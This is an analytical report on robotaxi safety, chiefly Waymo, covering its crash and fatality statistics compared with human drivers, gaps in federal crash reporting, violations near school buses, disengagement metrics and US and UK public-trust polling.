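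Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected. If about half of the 404 would have begun with the driver's own mistake, a car that made no mistakes would still have had around 200. Waymo's cars must also have avoided crashing in most of the conflicts that other drivers started, whether by slowing down early or by emergency braking.

Waymo's crash record on public roads matches its test results in two ways, which is the best available sign that those results carry over to the road. In the 16 reconstructed conflicts from Chandler, the ADS did better than the attentive human driver in left turns across its path, and its road record is also strongest at intersections. Waymo's tests don't count a collision against the ADS if it involves only the rear of the car, and rear-end crashes have fallen least on the road. The match is suggestive, but data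 from one company with a careful fleet can't show that the tests caused the improvement.

The record also leaves out situations in which Waymo's cars make some of their worst mistakes. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car was not approved for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV pulled out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

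This crash would not count in Waymo's comparison even if it had happened on a city street, because nobody touched the Waymo. Police records also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison treats Waymo and human drivers equally in that respect. But a car that often stops in odd places may cause more of these crashes than a human driver does. Waymo responds that the data include vehicles that run into a stopped Waymo, but they still leave out vehicles that crash while avoiding one.

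### Deaths

At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in 3.3 deaths on average. The chance of no deaths over that distance would be about 4%, by the earlier formula for miles without a failure.

People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, however. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and drove away. He died in hospital, according to *Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's crash record. With one death counted, the probability that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have so few deaths rises to about 16%. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports. Waymo's data don't include this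 crash, because they end before August and Dallas is not among the five areas they cover. Another car also hit the victim in both crashes, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include such cases.

The national death rate is also the wrong unit. When two cars crash and one person dies, it counts one death, but both drivers have been in a fatal crash. The Waymo crash with the motorcyclist should therefore be compared with the rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS data include 4,895 such involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. The chance of at most one would be about 2%, and of at most two about 6%.

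A single death missing from the public accounts would therefore move the result across the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The human rate may also be too high for this comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and slower crashes kill fewer people. Human drivers would be in about four fatal crashes over the distance Waymo covers in a year at its early 2026 pace, so a few more years of driving should give a much clearer answer.

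### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. It does not require them to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and other companies release very little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. These are the reports for 2021 to 2024, including cars with an operator on board:

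| Company | Crashes reviewed | Would or might have been reported to police | Driverless mileage available to the IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | Yes |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | No |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | No |
| Others | 54 | 10 | No |

Ten reportable crashes could be a good or bad record for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, depending on how many miles its cars had driven. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Zoox's rate would be about 75% lower than that if its cars had driven ten million miles, but about two and a half times as high if they had driven one million.

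Tesla is even harder to assess. Most Teslas on the road have driver assistance that a person must supervise, and that person may prevent many of the crashes the system would have had. Crash rates from those miles therefore don't show how safe the cars would be without a driver. Tesla, Zoox and Waymo all claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, but only Waymo has published enough data for others to check. The newspaper adds that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin.

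The American order does not apply to driving in China. Comparing a Chinese robotaxi company's crash total with Waymo's percentages would be meaningless without the company's driverless mileage, a full list of its crashes and a human benchmark from the same streets.

Researchers without mileage data can still compare the types of crashes that companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports, but does not measure crash rates. Teoh and colleagues classed 29% of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes as side-on impacts, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Without crash rates, Cruise's higher share could mean that it was worse at junctions or that it was better at avoiding other types of crashes.

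Crash totals are misleading without the miles driven and the severity of each crash. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, according to Infobae, but many reported collisions are trivial. Excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

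The order originally covered any physical contact, so one company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, so a drop in reports after that date is not evidence that the cars became safer.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want NHTSA to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions and to mark the most complete report on each crash. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The mileage requirement would be the most valuable change, and companies must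 already record that data to run their fleets.

### Breaking rules without crashing

Waymo's low injury rate is consistent with its repeated violations near school buses and work zones, because most violations hurt nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet illegally passed 100 stopped school buses and that each pass had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child. The expected number of injuries would be 0.1, too small to notice among the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record. Yet each pass would be as dangerous as about 1,500 miles of the fleet's ordinary driving, and children would bear almost all of the risk.

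A crash rate per mile averages over all driving, so it can be low even if the car regularly mishandles a rare situation. A rate per encounter with that situation would show the problem. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so its rates don't reflect the incursions into closed freeway lanes.

In June 2026, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and coming within inches of pedestrians who were crossing legally, Scripps News reports. Waymo called these largely isolated incidents and said the overwhelming majority of its rides were uneventful. Its fleet gives half a million rides a week, so both accounts can be true. A red team can stage scenarios based on these incidents, but nobody can say whether the cars behave worse than human drivers without knowing how many red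 lights and pedestrians they encountered.

### Disengagement counts

A disengagement occurs when the operator of a test car takes over from the ADS or the system hands back control. Miles driven per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank companies because it depends on how nervous the operators are as well as on how good the software is. An operator who takes over at the first doubt makes the car look worse. The Uber operator in Tempe was watching her phone, so no disengagement was added to the count in the seconds when taking over could have saved a life.

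The choice of test routes affects the disengagement rate just as much. A company can lower its rate by testing on quiet suburban roads, while one that sends its cars to look for difficult junctions will have more disengagements because it is testing properly. It is also hard to tell from most takeovers how dangerous the situation was, since the car might have been about to hit a cyclist or only about to miss a turn. The rate can't be measured once cars run without an operator on board.

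Engineers learn more by simulating what would have happened without the takeover, as Waymo did to check its scenario library. But an outside researcher would need the recordings and a trustworthy simulator to repeat this. In the most serious cases, where an operator took over to avoid an imminent crash and the car crashed anyway, Teoh and colleagues sensibly counted the crash against the ADS.

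## Public trust

Most Americans believe an ordinary driver is safer than a driverless car. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 adult US citizens, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% chose the driverless car. Waymo's crash record suggests that its own cars are safer than ordinary drivers, at least on city streets. But YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and no other company has published enough data to judge how safe its cars are.

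### What the polls measure

Pollsters measure several things that news reports call trust. Someone may fear robotaxis and still want the city to allow them, or may ride in one every week and want stricter rules. The American Automobile Association (AAA) asks drivers about fear, and *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) gives the results. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey about comfort and use.

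| Subject | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of riding in a self-driving vehicle | AAA, January 2025, 888 drivers | 61% afraid, 26% unsure, 13% would trust it |
| Comfort with riding in a driverless car | Pew, February 2026, 5,119 adults | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Wish to ride in one, given the chance | YouGov, May 2026 | 32% would, 55% would not, 4% already had |
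| Actual use | Pew, February 2026 | 5% ride, 93% do not |
| Driverless taxis in one's own city or town | YouGov, May 2026 | 31% support, 51% oppose |

Estimates of how many people ride in driverless cars vary. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Arizona State University researchers Batur and Pendyala, puts the share at 7% of adults in early 2026. An October 2025 Gallup poll put it at about 10%, according to the Miami Herald. The industry research firm Cox Automotive reported 18% in 2026, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Growth in use can't explain why Gallup's figure is higher than the Pew Research Center's (2026), because Gallup asked first. Wording may explain some of the difference. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car" and specified a car without a driver. People who answer a looser question may count a ride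 in a Tesla with driver assistance.

People also have objections to driverless taxis that even a perfect crash record would not resolve. In YouGov's poll, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage, the same share that named technical malfunctions.

### Fear since 2017

The share of drivers afraid of autonomous vehicles rose from 63% in 2017 to over 70% in early 2019, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The Tempe crash happened between the two polls, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the increase. AAA later changed its survey method, and only its results from 2021 onwards are comparable with one another, according to AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*.

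In the comparable years, AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that fear of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* puts it at 66% in 2024, and it was 61% in January 2025. If the samples were all about the same size, the rise was too large to be chance, but the seven-point fall from 2023 to 2025 is only just larger than sampling error would explain. AAA published the 68% figure in March 2023, seven months before the Cruise crash in San Francisco, and fear was no higher in the first survey after the crash, so these figures don't show that the dragging made people more afraid.

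AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a longer series of surveys, with about 2,000 respondents each summer. Over those years, drivers' trust in fully self-driving vehicles to prevent crashes fell, and so did their comfort with robotaxis. Their comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose, so a general dislike of automation doesn't explain the decline. The foundation suspects that news of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes caused it. This is plausible but still a guess, because the analysis doesn't link respondents' answers to the news they had seen.

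Opinion may have begun to recover. In an earlier wave of YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, conducted no later than September 2025, 19% of respondents expected driverless cars to improve road safety. By May 2026, 28% did. The share who would feel safe as a passenger rose only slightly, from 26% in a still earlier YouGov poll to 29%.

### Places with robotaxis

Los Angeles County is one of Waymo's largest markets, yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted its safety. In a Texas poll run by an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, 36% of respondents in Austin considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Poll*. Austin has had the service longest, and its school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away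 from loading buses. Waymo operates in all three cities, so the poll doesn't show what people think in places without it.

In the western United States, where robotaxis are most common, 22% of respondents told YouGov that they were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. The gap is too large to be sampling error, but the regions also differ in weather and in how people travel. Neiss writes that respondents in an April 2026 DHM Research poll of 666 adults were least comfortable with driverless cars in snow or ice.

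In October 2025, 79% of people in Britain told YouGov that they had little or no trust in driverless taxis. Britain had none open to the public at the time. In a similar YouGov poll in America, the share was 74%, but most Americans don't have the service in their own city either, so the similarity is weak evidence about whether having it affects trust. A better study would ask people the same questions before and after their city gets robotaxis, and also ask people in a similar city that doesn't get them. Waymo's expansion in 2026 offered many opportunities for such a study.

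### Does riding make people comfortable?

Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults and found that 72% of those who had ridden in a self-driving car would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. They write that experience "strongly shapes attitudes". But the figures could look the same even if riding changed nobody's mind, if people who were already comfortable were more likely to take a ride. Suppose a quarter of adults were comfortable from the start, and 20% of them had taken a ride, compared with 2.6% of the rest. About 7% of all adults would then have ridden, and about 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be comfortable, which matches the survey.

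In a Cox survey reported in Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 83% of riders said their view of the vehicles had improved after a ride. This is somewhat better evidence that riding improves people's opinions, but the riders were recalling their earlier views and had chosen to ride. Giving free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers would separate the effect of riding from the traits of people who choose to ride.

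### Blame after a crash

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to divide blame for hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes in a car shared by a person and a machine, people blamed the machine less.

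Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in shared-control cars, and that juries may therefore be a poor way to set safety standards for them. The Tempe crash fits this pattern, since Uber's software and its operator both failed and a court sentenced the operator. One case can't confirm the finding, however, because criminal law treats a person and a company differently. The experiment is also less relevant to a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, where no human operator can share the blame.

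### How much safer people want the cars to be

In Cox's survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to measure how much safer self-driving vehicles would need to be in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* They described different levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles to 499 people and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

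Waymo's own comparison found that its cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would meet the lower standard. The insurance institute's count of all reportable crashes gives a factor of about three, which would fall short of that standard. These comparisons are loose because a stated tolerance for traffic risk doesn't correspond exactly to either kind of crash.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) examines why the demands are so high, using three studies with 4,566 participants in total. It points to two biases. People show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a program even when it performs better than a person. Most also think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver still seems worse to them than their own driving. YouGov's results are consistent with this. The share of respondents who considered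 a human-driven car safer than a driverless one rose from 65% to 72% when they were to be the driver themselves.

These biases proved hard to overcome, and Shariff and colleagues suggest that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much. That may be good marketing advice, but it isn't a reason for regulators to ask for less evidence. Some people who demand a wide safety margin may doubt the companies' numbers.

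### Trust after an error

In *The More You Know* (2020), Kraus, Scholz and colleagues measured people's trust repeatedly as they sat in a simulated automated car. Trust grew during the first minutes, fell after a malfunction, and recovered as the car drove on without further errors. In a second experiment, participants who received more information about the system beforehand showed no such drop after the malfunction.

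The result suggests that people can forgive an error if they knew it might happen. But the participants were in a simulator, where nobody could be hurt, and they kept using the system after it failed. Someone who reads about a robotaxi passing a school bus may never ride in one, and so never have the uneventful trips that could restore their trust. Waymo's violations also recurred after announced repairs, unlike a single malfunction followed by good driving.

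### Would published test results help?

In an April 2026 poll, 61% of respondents said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless cars, and 76% supported a "vision test" for the cars, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The group campaigns for such rules, and respondents were predicting their own feelings. They may be right, but a poll can't show how they would feel once cars were certified.

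Publishing a good safety record has evidently not been enough to win public trust. Waymo has released its crash data for years, yet in May 2026 more people expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries (34%) than to reduce them (21%). Many people have probably never seen the data, since 40% didn't know whether driverless taxis operated in their state.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to see Waymo's own figures, the insurance institute's independent count, a government certificate or nothing, then asking them weeks later whether they would take a ride. Another group should see an official-looking seal with no evidence behind it. If the seal reassured people as much as the independent count did, certification would be raising trust without making it more accurate.

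Red-team results would be the hardest to publish. A company that searches thoroughly finds more failures than one that barely looks, so a bare list of failures would make the careful company look worse. Publishing each failure with its repair and the result of rerunning the scenario would be fairer. An outside tester should choose some of the scenarios, because otherwise companies could fill the list with easy ones.

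### Trust in the wrong places

Trust can also be too high. Roughly one in five people in Batur and Pendyala's survey would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and past riders were about three times as likely to say so. This lends some support to Millard-Ball's prediction about pedestrians and cautious cars. Crossing more readily is also risky, because a pedestrian can't tell from the kerb whether a car has detected her.

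In the AAA Foundation's survey, drivers' trust rose only for systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Drivers also felt safest with these systems, perhaps because someone can take over, although the operator in Tempe failed to do so in time. Nobody has comparable crash rates for supervised and unsupervised systems, so it is unclear which are safer.

### What should earn acceptance

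Waymo's leaders argue that overall safety should decide whether the public accepts the cars. By the company's own comparison, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. By this reasoning, a city that delays the service because of a few alarming videos accepts injuries that get no news coverage. The argument holds only for miles that people would otherwise have driven, because a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds a car to the street.

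School districts and some local officials give more weight to repeated violations. The children at a stopped bus didn't choose the service, and a good average safety record over millions of miles doesn't protect them if the car handles that one situation badly. A violation that recurs after an announced repair also suggests that the company's tests missed something. It is reasonable to ask more of Waymo than of human drivers, who also pass school buses, because Waymo can keep its whole fleet away from a school with one instruction, while a city can't correct thousands of drivers at once.

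The two positions conflict less if officials use them for different decisions. Overall injury rates should largely determine whether a service may operate. The rate of violations per encounter should determine where and when, as California did when it closed the freeways to Waymo but left the city streets open. Both decisions require candour from companies because the crash statistics come largely from their own reports. A company that withholds facts from officials, as Cruise did about the dragging, weakens the evidence for its safety as well as its reputation, which can justify suspending the entire service.

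Demand for oversight is unlikely to fade as more people ride in autonomous vehicles. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and the share was about the same among riders and non-riders. In Texas, according to Fox 7 Austin, a company can obtain state authorization by submitting its own written statement that its vehicles are able to obey traffic law. A school district can't check such a statement, but it could check a monthly count of how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many they passed.
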